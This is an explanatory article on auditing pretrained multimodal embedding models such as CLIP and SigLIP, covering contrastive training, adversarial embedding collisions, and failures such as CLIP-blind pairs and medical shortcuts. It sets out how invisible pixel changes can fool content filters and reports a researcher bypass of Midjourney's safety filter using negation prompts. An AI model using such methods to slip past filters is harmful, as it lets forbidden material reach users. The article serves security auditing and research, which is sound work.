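# Security risks, auditing and documentation of pretrained embedding models in multimodal systems

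## What embedding models do and how products use them

An embedding model, or encoder, is a trained neural network that converts an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Inputs with related content get similar embeddings. A multimodal encoder accepts several kinds of input, or modalities, and maps them into one shared embedding space, so software can measure how well a photograph fits a sentence by comparing their embeddings. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, covers images and text. Meta's ImageBind also covers sound and thermal images.

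Search engines, content filters, chatbots that accept pictures and some robots use embeddings. Many of the companies behind these products download a checkpoint (a file of trained weights) or pay for access to one instead of training their own encoder, so they inherit its defects. An attacker can make changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice but give it the embedding of something else. Someone may have planted a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) during training. Even without an attacker, the encoder may confuse things that people easily tell apart, without this showing in its benchmark scores. A downstream builder (anyone who builds a product on someone else's encoder) can audit the encoder for these defects before deployment, or learn about them from the encoder's provider if the provider documents them.

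### Embeddings as directions

An embedding of *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space, or equally an arrow from the origin to that point. The encoder that *Clipstral* (2026) describes, from the French company Mistral, uses 1,024 numbers. To measure how alike two embeddings *u* and *v* are, most products take the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

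This cosine similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the arrows' lengths, so encoders commonly rescale every embedding to length 1, which makes the cosine equal to the dot product.

### Contrastive training

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images collected from the internet with their accompanying text. They trained an image encoder and a text encoder together to match each image in a set with the text that came with it. In their first attempts, they had trained a network to predict the words of each caption. Matching whole captions was about four times as efficient as the better of those attempts.

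One step of the training runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of *B* image-text pairs. For CLIP, *B* was 32,768.
2. Pass every image through the image encoder and every text through the text encoder, and rescale the resulting vectors to length 1.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every image with every text. This fills a *B* × *B* table, with the *B* true pairs on its diagonal and, at CLIP's batch size, over a billion false pairs everywhere else.
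4. Multiply the table by a number γ and turn each row, and then each column, into probabilities.
5. Adjust the weights of both encoders so that the true pairs get more of the probability and the false pairs less.

The quantity that training drives down is the contrastive loss. Let $v_i$ be the embedding of the *i*-th image and $t_j$ that of the *j*-th text, and write $s_{ij} = \gamma\cos(v_i, t_j)$ for their entry in the multiplied table. Each true pair then has two probabilities:

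$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_{ii})}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(s_{ij})} \qquad q_i = \frac{\exp(s_{ii})}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(s_{ji})}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the right text given image *i*, among all the texts in the batch, and $q_i$ is the probability of the right image given text *i*. Both fractions are softmax functions, which turn any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The loss of CLIP, which *Clipstral* also uses, averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities over the batch:

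$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{\ln p_i + \ln q_i}{2}$$

The factor γ controls how sharply the softmax separates high scores from slightly lower ones. Its inverse, τ = 1/γ, is the temperature. Radford and colleagues let the network learn τ from a starting value of 0.07 and capped γ at 100 because training became unstable above that. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) found that every CLIP model in its study had ended at this cap, with a temperature of exactly 0.01.

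SigLIP, Google's widely used alternative, drops the softmax from training. It treats each cell of the table as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the image and text belong together, so the loss for one pair no longer depends on the rest of the batch (Zhai, Mustafa et al., 2023, *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*). The score for a pair is still a scaled cosine, with a learned constant added. People usually put the softmax back when they use SigLIP to classify images (*BiCLIP*, 2026).

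The literature says that such training "aligns" the modalities. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) defines an encoder's alignment on a set of related pairs as the mean cosine similarity between the two halves of each pair. An encoder has high alignment if, for example, it maps a picture of a dog close to a recording of a bark, and an "adversarial alignment" attack forces two vectors together. This meaning is unrelated to the one in AI safety, where alignment usually means that a model's behaviour accords with human intentions or values.

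### A worked example

Suppose an encoder produces embeddings of only three numbers. A photograph of a dog gets (2, 3, 6). The caption "a photo of a dog" gets (1, 2, 2), and "a photo of a wolf" gets (2, 1, 2). The photograph's vector has length √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7, and both captions have length 3. The cosine similarities are then

$$\text{dog: } \frac{2\cdot1+3\cdot2+6\cdot2}{7\cdot3}=\frac{20}{21}\approx0.952 \qquad \text{wolf: } \frac{2\cdot2+3\cdot1+6\cdot2}{7\cdot3}=\frac{19}{21}\approx0.905$$

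They differ by less than 0.05. With γ = 100, the scores become 95.2 and 90.5, and the softmax gives

$$P(\text{dog}) = \frac{e^{95.24}}{e^{95.24}+e^{90.48}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4.76}} \approx 0.992$$

which leaves 0.008 for the wolf. At CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07 the same cosines would give 0.66 and 0.34. If this were a training step and the dog caption were the true one, the photograph's term in the loss would be about 0.01; if the wolf caption were the true one, it would be about 4.8, and training would push hard to change the vectors.

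If the photograph's embedding moves to (3, 2, 6), its cosine with the old embedding is 48/49, or about 0.98, so it has barely moved. But the two captions swap scores, and the wolf caption now gets 99.2%, which shows that a high score can depend on a very small difference in angle.

The softmax also cannot indicate that none of the captions fits. It divides a total of 1 among the captions the builder supplies, so a photograph of a teapot would still be scored as some mixture of dog and wolf. Real encoders also align matching inputs less closely than the toy example does. Zhang and colleagues found that related inputs from different modalities are only fairly weakly aligned, which leaves room for an attacker to bring an unrelated pair closer together than any genuine one.

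### What products do with the vectors

Zero-shot classification extends the worked example to more captions. The builder writes one caption for each class, the text encoder embeds them, and the product assigns each image to the class whose caption scores highest. The builder needs no labelled examples. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% this way on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object classes, matching an older network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. By late 2026, Meta's PE-Core-G scored 85.2%, the highest in the comparison that *Clipstral* reports.

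The wording of the captions affects the result. Using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare class name raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 such templates added another 3.5. Bare names can be ambiguous. In ImageNet, for example, "crane" refers to both a machine and a bird. Two products with the same encoder can therefore classify the same image differently because their builders worded the captions differently.

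For retrieval, a product embeds its whole collection once, stores the vectors in an index, and returns the stored items nearest to each query. The query can be a sentence or another image. When Mistral announced its encoder in November 2026, it noted that search, classification and the removal of duplicate images all use the same nearest-neighbour lookup. The lookup also works for documents. NVIDIA's *llama nemotron embed vl 1b v2*, for example, encodes queries and documents separately into vectors of 2,048 numbers.

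A content filter can compare an image with written descriptions of forbidden material and block the image if the similarity score passes a threshold, or it can run a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, on the image's embedding. An attacker who controls the embedding can make either kind of filter fail. Zhang and colleagues describe both hiding harmful content from a detector and making harmless content look dangerous.

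The most common everyday use is probably the chatbot that accepts images. Here the encoder usually supplies more than one vector per image. In the common pipeline, described in *MS-Resampler* (2026), the encoder produces a set of visual features, a small network called the projector converts them to the language model's input format, and the language model processes them alongside the words. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives figures for Google's Gemma 3, in which a SigLIP encoder with about 417 million parameters divides an 896 × 896 image into 4,096 patches and computes a vector for each. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches reduces them to 256, which then pass through the projector. Robots can use the same components. The navigation agent in *Anticipate Before Acting* (2026) processes images with a SigLIP encoder and projector, both of which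 stay fixed while the rest of the system trains.

### Three deployment interfaces

These uses rely on different outputs of the encoder. *Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026) uses the term "deployment interface" for the way a product takes output from a checkpoint, and sorts these interfaces into three classes.

| Interface | What the product reads | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|
| Image vectors | The image encoder's output alone | Classifiers trained on image embeddings, duplicate removal, visual input to chatbots and robots |
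| Text vectors | The text encoder's output alone | Embeddings of prompts and search queries |
| Image-text score | The scaled cosine γ·cos(*v*, *t*) | Zero-shot classification, text-to-image search, reranking of results, choosing the best of several generated images |

Some products use only half of an embedding model. The robot model in *DINO-WAM* (2026) pairs CLIP's text encoder with DINOv2, an image encoder from a different family, so a flaw in CLIP's handling of images would not affect it. Which part a product uses matters for testing because a defect can be obvious through one interface and undetectable through another, as Xiang and colleagues show for backdoors. Chatbots use the grid of patch vectors rather than the single embedding that the encoder makes from them, so a test that checks only the single embedding may miss what the language model receives.

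### Why builders reuse a frozen checkpoint

Few builders have the data and hardware to train an encoder. CLIP's largest vision transformer took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) trained its models on 40 billion examples, drawing on a collection of 10 billion images and using up to 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. Image training for Mistral's encoder drew on a pool of 7.6 billion pairs and took about 75,000 processor-hours on Nvidia's H100. But Mistral offers the finished checkpoint on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a licence that allows commercial use, and builders can load it with a few lines of code.

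Many builders who download a checkpoint leave it frozen, with its weights unchanged, rather than training it further. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), which describes a small cybersecurity chatbot, says that the projector and language model can adapt enough on their own and that freezing the encoder halves the memory needed for intermediate results. Further training can also make a model worse. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) reports that continuing to train CLIP at its original starting temperature of 0.07 lowered zero-shot accuracy by 3.92 points and image-to-text retrieval on one benchmark by 9, while training at 0.01 improved both. A company with a large search index would also have to embed its whole collection again if the weights changed, because new weights would produce new vectors.

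*Clipstral* divides the encoders in current use into dual encoders, which have separate networks for images and text, and embedders that adapt a single vision-language model to both. The first group includes SigLIP 2 and TIPSv2 from Google, Perception Encoder (the PE-Core models) and MetaCLIP 2 from Meta, and Mistral's own model. The second includes Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Google's EmbeddingGemma 2. Gemini Embedding 2, Voyage multimodal-3.5 and Cohere Embed are available only through their owners' APIs, so builders cannot inspect the weights.

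Developers often reuse the same few checkpoints inside other models. NVIDIA built its document embedder from a SigLIP 2 checkpoint and a Llama language model, and its C-RADIOv4 image encoder relies on SigLIP 2's text encoder. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranked combinations of encoder and language model, and those using SigLIP 2 variants took the first nine places. Tschannen and colleagues kept the original SigLIP architecture in SigLIP 2 so that existing users could swap in the new weights.

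### What an attacker can see and change

Research on attacks states how much access the attacker has to the encoder. Zhang and colleagues use the standard distinctions.

- **White-box access** means that the attacker has the architecture and the weights, and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the embedding. Anyone has this access to an open checkpoint.
- In a **transfer** attack, the attacker cannot reach the target encoder. They prepare the input on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and rely on the target to react in the same way. The more the two models resemble each other, the better the odds.
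- With **query access**, the attacker can send inputs to the target and read what comes back, as any paying customer of a commercial embedding service can. They search by trial and error, and they may start from an input that already fools a surrogate.

The perturbation bound, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any single pixel or audio value. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 allows each one to shift at most 8 steps. The bound is a rough proxy for the requirement that a person should not notice the change.

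Projected gradient descent is the usual way to find a harmful change within that bound. The attacker computes which direction of change in each pixel would most reduce a chosen loss, takes a small step in that direction, limits each pixel's total change to ε, and repeats. To attack an encoder, Zhang and colleagues use a loss of 1 minus the cosine similarity between the altered input's embedding and a target's embedding, so the attacker doesn't need to know which product will use the embedding.

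## Why unlike inputs can share an embedding and like inputs can differ

An attacker who adjusts an image's pixels towards a chosen embedding usually succeeds, even against an encoder with excellent benchmark scores. Those scores come from a sample of inputs, and when the sample is small compared with the range of possible inputs, nobody knows how the encoder behaves between the tested points. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, argue that this is true of all current encoders, since even the largest dataset covers the possible images "very sparsely". They also propose an explanation of how encoders behave between those points, which starts from a count of dimensions.

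### Counting dimensions

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers. ImageBind reduces these to an embedding of 1,024 numbers. If someone changes the image very slightly, each number in the embedding changes by approximately a weighted sum of the pixel changes (the first-order approximation). The embedding is unchanged to first order if all 1,024 sums are zero. That gives 1,024 equations in 150,528 unknowns, so at least 149,504 independent directions of change leave the embedding unchanged to first order. Rescaling every embedding to length 1 confines it to the surface of a sphere, which raises that minimum by one.

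### A three-pixel example

Take an encoder that maps a greyscale image of three pixels, with values *a*, *b* and *c*, to two numbers:

$$z_1 = 10(a-b) \qquad z_2 = 0.1(a+b-2c)$$

The embedding responds very differently to changes in three perpendicular directions. In the sensitive direction, which raises *a* and lowers *b* equally, it moves about 14 units for each unit of change. In a weak direction, which raises *a* and *b* equally and lowers *c* by twice as much, it moves about 0.24 units for each unit of change. Raising all three pixels equally is a null direction and leaves the embedding unchanged.

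| Image | Pixels | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (50, 52, 40) | (−20, 2.2) |
| Original after a 2-step sensitive change | (52, 50, 40) | (20, 2.2) |
| The same, after a further weak change of 10 to 20 steps | (62, 60, 20) | (20, 8.2) |
| A much brighter image | (152, 150, 140) | (20, 2.2) |

The top two images, the dark original and its altered version, look identical, but their embeddings point in almost opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.98). The bright image differs from the altered original by 100 steps in every pixel, yet the two have exactly the same embedding because they differ only by a null change. A small sensitive change to the dark original was therefore enough to give it the embedding of a bright image.

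Ignoring brightness helps an encoder recognise an object in both sun and shade, but it is a fault in a product that has to tell day from night.

### What Salman and colleagues measured

For a real encoder *f*, the weights in the first-order approximation form a table called the Jacobian, *J*, with a row for each number in the embedding and a column for each pixel value. In ImageBind it measures 1,024 × 150,528. Near an image $x_0$,

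$$f(x_0+\Delta x) \approx f(x_0) + J\,\Delta x$$

The null space at $x_0$ contains every change for which $J\,\Delta x = 0$. Salman and colleagues call the directions perpendicular to it the normal space. A singular value decomposition splits the normal space into at most 1,024 perpendicular directions and gives the strength of the encoder's response along each, as 14 and 0.24 do for the toy encoder. The Jacobian has to be recomputed for each image because its weights change.

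An equivalence class is the set of all inputs that share one embedding. Any product that uses only the embedding must treat all of these inputs the same way, however different they look.

To measure how fast the embedding changes along a direction *d* of length 1, Salman and colleagues use a local directional Lipschitz constant. It is the smallest *L* for which

$$\|f(x_0+\beta d)-f(x_0+\alpha d)\| \le L\,|\beta-\alpha|$$

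whenever α and β stay within a small fixed range around zero. A large *L* means that a short step in that direction can move the embedding a long way.

The experiments mainly used ImageBind, whose image encoder is a CLIP model with 630 million parameters. The constants were consistently small for 10,000 random directions inside the null space. They were about 10,000 times larger along the directions that the optimisation procedure followed to match one image's embedding to another's. The embedding was also about 100 times more sensitive along these matching directions than along random directions drawn from the whole pixel space.

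The comparison with random directions explains why ordinary camera noise does so little harm. On average, only 0.7% of a random direction's squared length (1,024/150,528) lies in the normal space. If the encoder responded equally along all 1,024 normal directions, the most sensitive direction would change the embedding only about twelve times as much as a typical random one. A hundredfold gap implies that a few directions account for most of the response. The singular values that Salman and colleagues plot for one ImageNet image are consistent with this, as several are much larger than the rest.

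Their matching procedure is gradient descent on the distance between the two embeddings. Each step changes the pixels by a multiple of $J^{T}$ times the remaining difference. This change always lies in the normal space and favours the directions with the strongest response, so the procedure finds the sensitive directions without a separate search. Tiny changes to many pixels also add up. Raising every value in an image by one level is invisible, but the change has a total length of √150,528, or about 388 levels, more than the 255 needed to take a single value from minimum to maximum.

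The procedure worked on every image tested, from ImageNet and two other collections. Altered pictures of a church, golf carts, a flower pot, a cauliflower and a strawberry all had nearly the same embedding as a photograph of a boy with a fish, and ImageBind classified them like that photograph. The altered pictures looked unchanged; for one set, the paper shows the pixel differences multiplied by 50 to make them visible. Smaller CLIP models and several other vision transformers gave similar results. In *Unaligning Everything* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024), the same group matched images to arbitrary texts.

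### Testing the argument

From these measurements Salman and colleagues draw a broad conclusion. Their argument has four premises:

1. An image has far more numbers than its embedding, so every image has a null space.
2. The network is close to linear over sizeable regions, so these null spaces extend and join into large sets of very different images with one embedding.
3. Gradient descent can give any image the embedding of any other through an invisible change.
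4. Benchmarks sample too few inputs to reveal this.

They conclude that the embeddings capture meaning only to a limited extent and that, until this is fixed, such models "should not be used for critical applications".

The dimension count is correct, and collisions must exist even without the first-order approximation. An image with 8 bits per value takes 1,204,224 bits, while an embedding of 1,024 numbers at 32 bits each takes 32,768. On average, at least 2^1,171,456 different images therefore share each possible embedding, but almost all of these images are static that no camera would produce.

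Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that ImageNet's images vary in only 26 to 43 independent ways, although each consists of 150,528 values. An embedding of 1,024 numbers has ample room to keep such images distinct, so its smaller size alone does not force any two photographs to share an embedding.

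Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) give better evidence against dimensions as the explanation in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They found that they could easily give an image nearly the same internal representation as a completely different one. They then repeated the experiment on networks of the same design that had undergone adversarial training, in which the network learns from deliberately altered images. When they matched a target's representation in these networks, the altered image came to resemble the target. If they kept the image close to its starting point, they could not get near the target's representation. Both sets of networks had the same number of inputs and outputs, so the difference came from training.

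Salman and colleagues suggest that one cause of the problem is that transformers do not require inputs to be aligned to have similar embeddings. But Engstrom and colleagues got their result with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, so the problem can't be unique to transformers.

The weakest premise, as stated, is that the network is nearly linear. Salman and colleagues describe the space as made of flat pieces because they assume that the network uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and is linear on either side of zero. Many transformers instead use curved functions such as GELU, and all standard ones contain a softmax, which is also curved. The null directions at one image therefore apply only near that image, and moving far along one of them generally changes the embedding.

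A weaker version of the claim still holds. Where the Jacobian has 1,024 independent rows, the inputs with exactly the same embedding form a curved surface of 149,504 dimensions instead of a flat one. Following that surface means recomputing the null directions after every short step. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) did something similar with image classifiers in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*. They started from a picture of a goose and moved towards one of a Scottish terrier, at each step removing the part of the change that would affect the classifier's confidence in "goose" and correcting for any drift. The final picture looked like a terrier, but the classifier was still highly confident that it was a goose. It also remained confident at every point on the straight line between the two pictures. However, they had to keep only one number steady, whereas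 an embedding has 1,024, and a path that preserves one class score may change the embedding considerably.

In some models, part of the null space consists of input changes that leave the embedding exactly the same, however large they are. A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches and passes each through a linear layer. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examined this layer in several pretrained models. ViT-base with 32 × 32 patches turns 3,072 pixel values into 768 numbers, which leaves 2,304 null dimensions in every patch. A 224 × 224 image has 49 patches and therefore 112,896 null dimensions, three quarters of the input space. ViT-large with 16 × 16 patches has no null dimensions in this layer, because it turns 768 values into 1,024 numbers. Two encoders with embeddings of equal length can therefore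 discard information in different places.

The matching images are the strongest part of the evidence for anyone worried about attack. They show that someone with access to the weights can easily produce a collision between a natural photograph and an invisibly altered one. Because an optimiser searched for these collisions, they don't show how often two unaltered photographs collide. Collisions also occur in ordinary data, but only a search of that data can give their frequency.

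The search for the matched images began from an unrelated photograph and stayed close to it, which might alone explain why they look unlike their targets. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, removed that bias by starting from random noise and adjusting it until it produced nearly the same activity in a network as a natural image did. They call the results model metamers, after the physically different lights that people see as the same colour. When volunteers sorted the metamers into 16 categories, they did little better than chance on those matched at the last stages of the networks. Most other networks could not recognise these metamers either, so much of what each network was insensitive to was specific to that network rather than required by the task. Adversarial training made the metamers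 easier to recognise, but never as recognisable as natural images. Like the matched images, metamers are optimised inputs, and Feather and colleagues note that their method may not sample a network's metamers evenly.

Research on language models makes the same distinction between natural and constructed inputs. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) reports that an input generated to reproduce a language model's output need not resemble the original input, although the models are invertible on a restricted set of inputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard language model almost surely gives different prompts different internal states. They compared billions of pairs and found no collisions. Their theorem covers text, which consists of discrete symbols, whereas pixel values in the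 mathematical analysis vary continuously. The theorem also rules out only exact equality, but a search engine or content filter can fail when two embeddings are merely close.

Benchmarks are sparse even among natural images, which are far too numerous to check. Comparing benchmarks with all possible pixel patterns exaggerates the sparseness, since most of those patterns are static. But with 26 independent ways for images to vary, testing every combination of ten settings for each would still take 10^26 images. Benchmarks can estimate average accuracy on inputs like those they contain without complete coverage, but they can't bound a model's error on the worst input, which is the one an attacker will choose.

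The conclusion about critical applications follows when an outsider can supply or alter the input, as in a content filter. The optimised pairs are much less concerning for a factory camera that photographs the same parts under the same lights. Its builder would need evidence about natural errors instead.

### Useful invariance and harmful collisions

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, distinguish between a network being too sensitive to changes that don't matter for its task and being too invariant to changes that do. We can't identify either error from the geometry alone, because a Jacobian has no information about which changes matter.

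An encoder needs some invariance to be useful. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) compared CLIP with DINO, an image encoder trained without text, on pairs of images that one model rated above 0.8 in similarity and the other below 0.5. CLIP tended to group images of the same type of object even when their style or setting differed, while DINO emphasised visual resemblance. CLIP's grouping is useful for search, since a person who searches for "bicycle" wants drawings, photographs and street scenes.

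A blurred and a sharp photograph of the same dog are a harder case. People can tell them apart at a glance, so nearly equal embeddings would literally count as a collision. The closeness is useful in a photo library that people search by subject, but it is a defect in a camera app that picks the sharpest of ten shots. The stakes are higher with a toy gun and a real one. A shop's image search may reasonably show a replica beside the original, but a security system that can't separate them will either miss weapons or raise the alarm over toys. In each case the pixels and the embeddings are the same for both products. The closeness is a harmful collision when the product needs different answers for the two inputs and cannot get them from the embeddings.

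Two embeddings can have high cosine similarity and still differ enough for a later component to tell them apart. In the earlier worked example, the dog and wolf captions differed by less than 0.05 in cosine but produced a confident decision. A builder whose embeddings of toy and real guns have a similarity of 0.98 could train a small classifier on labelled embeddings and test whether it separates new examples. If it does, the encoder preserved the difference and the product failed to use it. If the two embeddings are identical, no later component can recover the difference from them.

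The way a product uses an embedding can also create collisions. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) explains that each caption in zero-shot classification acts as a linear classifier on the image's embedding. A filter with two captions, "a toy gun" and "a real gun", bases its decision only on the difference between the image's cosine similarities to each caption. Any change to the embedding that doesn't alter this difference won't affect the filter's decision, even if it would affect another product.

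The embeddings of the blurred and sharp dogs may also be further apart than is useful for a photo library. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, studied 47 encoders and found that many encode how an image was made as well as what it shows. Simple classifiers given only the embeddings could identify which of six levels of JPEG compression an image had undergone, with over 80% accuracy for the best image-text encoders. In one CLIP model's embedding space, 70% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or non-smartphone), compared with 59% for SigLIP and 54% for DINOv2.

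These traces can spoil a search even without an attacker. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one photograph from each pair to search for the other. Some encoders almost always ranked the matching photograph first when the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the match. But one of these encoders succeeded less than 85% of the time when the rest came from the same type of camera as the query. Image-text encoders were affected most. Ramos and colleagues suspect the reason is that these encoders are seldom trained on heavily altered copies of images, and in a smaller experiment, training with such copies did reduce the traces.

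Training an encoder to ignore all small changes can reduce oversensitivity, but it can also make the encoder ignore changes that matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered images by amounts that certain classifiers provably ignored, yet people saw a different class in the altered images. Even a certified prediction can therefore be wrong.

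## Failures learned from ordinary training data

A hidden failure is an error that arises without an attacker and that aggregate benchmark scores do not reveal. It can go unnoticed when few test inputs trigger it, since an error that affects 1% of the images lowers the average score by at most one percentage point. The encoder may also reach the right answer from the wrong evidence, which a benchmark counts as a success.

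Hidden failures fall into three kinds: collisions, shortcuts and unsafe associations. In a collision, the encoder gives different, unaltered inputs nearly the same embedding. In a shortcut, the embedding depends on something that merely appeared alongside the subject in the training data, such as lettering on an X-ray. In an unsafe association, the encoder links ordinary inputs with violent, sexual or hateful material.

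### Captions that share an embedding

*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduces MultiMon, a system that searches ordinary captions for collisions. It relies on what the paper calls erroneous agreement. If two inputs with different meanings produce the same output, at least one output must be wrong, and this is clear without labeling the correct answer. MultiMon works in three steps.

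1. **Scrape.** Take the sentences in a large collection and compute the similarity of every pair twice, once with CLIP's text encoder and once with a text-only model, DistilRoBERTa. Among the pairs that DistilRoBERTa scores below 0.7, keep the 150 that CLIP scores highest.
2. **Categorise.** Give these pairs to a language model and ask what kinds of difference the encoder overlooks.
3. **Generate.** Ask a language model for 82 new pairs of each kind, and count how many have a CLIP similarity above 0.88.

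With GPT-4 as the language model, MultiMon found 14 kinds of failure. CLIP confused sentences that differed in negation, quantity ("a few" and "many"), spatial arrangement or who did what to whom. For 12 of the 14 kinds, at least half of the new pairs passed the threshold. Without the scraped examples, the language models named only 2 of the 14.

Tong and colleagues then tested image generators, most of which used CLIP to encode the prompt. They generated images from 100 MultiMon pairs and from 100 control pairs, which were produced by the same procedure from random captions. They labelled the images without knowing which were from MultiMon pairs and which were from controls. At least one image was wrong in 80% of the MultiMon pairs, compared with about 20% of the controls. They had set the threshold at 0.88 because the failure rate jumped to 65% there, so about a third of the pairs at that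 level still gave correct images.

The same collisions can defeat a safety filter. The researchers exploited CLIP's weakness with negation and time to write prompts that described nothing forbidden but produced gory pictures in Midjourney. This took less than ten minutes of human work, and they sent Midjourney the results before publishing.

Of 27 inputs that had failed on CLIP-based generators, about 70% also failed on DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 text encoder, and on DALL-E 3, whose encoder is proprietary. These inputs were the examples in the paper's figures, so the rate for ordinary collisions may be lower. MultiMon also misses sentence pairs that both CLIP and DistilRoBERTa confuse, because its first step discards them.

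### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) applied the same idea to photographs, with DINOv2 as the second model. The researchers searched ImageNet and a collection of web images for what they called CLIP-blind pairs, which have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They examined 150 pairs by eye and wrote a simple question for each image, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

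People answered 95.7% of the 300 questions correctly. The questions came in pairs, and chatbots got credit for a pair only if they answered both questions correctly, so guessing would earn 25%. Of the chatbots tested, all from 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above that, and GPT-4V scored more than 50 percentage points below people.

A companion test, MMVP-VLM, examines encoders directly. It has 135 pairs of images, 15 for each of nine kinds of visual difference, and the encoder must match both images in a pair to their captions.

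| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Pairs matched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | 428 | 75.5 | 19.3 |
| MetaCLIP ViT-H/14, 224 pixels | 986 | 80.6 | 25.2 |
| EVA02 ViT-bigE/14+, 224 pixels | 5,045 | 82.0 | 33.3 |
| SigLIP SO/14, 224 pixels | 877 | 82.0 | 37.8 |
| DFN ViT-H/14, 224 pixels | 986 | 83.4 | 39.3 |
| DFN ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | 987 | 84.4 | 34.8 |

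The encoder with the best ImageNet score got six fewer pairs right than its low-resolution version, though a gap that small could be chance. The largest encoder wasn't the best on the pairs either. Most of the encoders improved on differences in colour and in an object's state, but still struggled with orientation, counting and position.

OpenAI's CLIP scores below the 25% expected from guessing. A collision should produce this result, because two images with almost the same embedding will usually both fit the same caption best, and the pair then counts as wrong. The comparison is also unfair to this encoder, because the researchers looked for pairs that it confuses. SigLIP and DFN may have blind pairs of their own, which the researchers did not look for.

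The chatbots LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which use CLIP's image encoder, tended to fail on the same kinds of difference as CLIP (correlation above 0.7). The correlation is based on only nine categories, but an experiment supports the link. As the researchers mixed more of DINOv2's features into LLaVA's visual input, the chatbot answered more of the pairs correctly, until DINOv2 supplied about three quarters of the mixture, but it became worse at following instructions.

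Several methods from 2025 train CLIP further, with better reported scores on MMVP-VLM. *un²CLIP* (2025) improved several versions of CLIP, and *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) improved CLIP using edited images and long captions. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) adjusted CLIP's embeddings to agree better with DINOv2's. DINOv2 also helped to select the test pairs, so part of that last improvement comes from how the test was built. New test pairs selected with a different reference model would make the test fairer.

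Newer encoders do better on general benchmarks. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, the best chatbot with a SigLIP 2 encoder averaged 55.0 over eleven benchmarks, and the best with OpenAI's CLIP averaged 49.8. Nearly half of that gap comes from two tests of reading text in images. None of the eleven benchmarks uses image pairs chosen because an encoder confuses them, so the average doesn't show whether SigLIP 2 has fewer collisions.

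### Shortcuts that pass to downstream classifiers

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Machine-learning researchers use the name for models that are right for the wrong reasons. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in encoders trained without class labels.

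The first case was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. A classifier trained on its embeddings to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, with a false alarm rate of 14%. The X-rays came from a large, older archive of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had no COVID cases, and a small mixed collection on GitHub, which had all of them. All the false alarms came from the GitHub images, where the classifier wrongly reported COVID in 40% of the healthy patients. Those images are more varied than the NIH images and closer to what a hospital would see.

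To find out what the encoder was relying on, Kauffmann and colleagues used a method called BiLRP, which explains the similarity of two images patch by patch. It first estimates how much each patch contributes to each number in the image's embedding. Let $r_{kp}$ be the contribution of patch *p* in the first image to the *k*-th number, and $r'_{kq}$ that of patch *q* in the second. The contribution of the two patches together is then

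$$R_{pq}=\sum_k r_{kp}\,r'_{kq}$$

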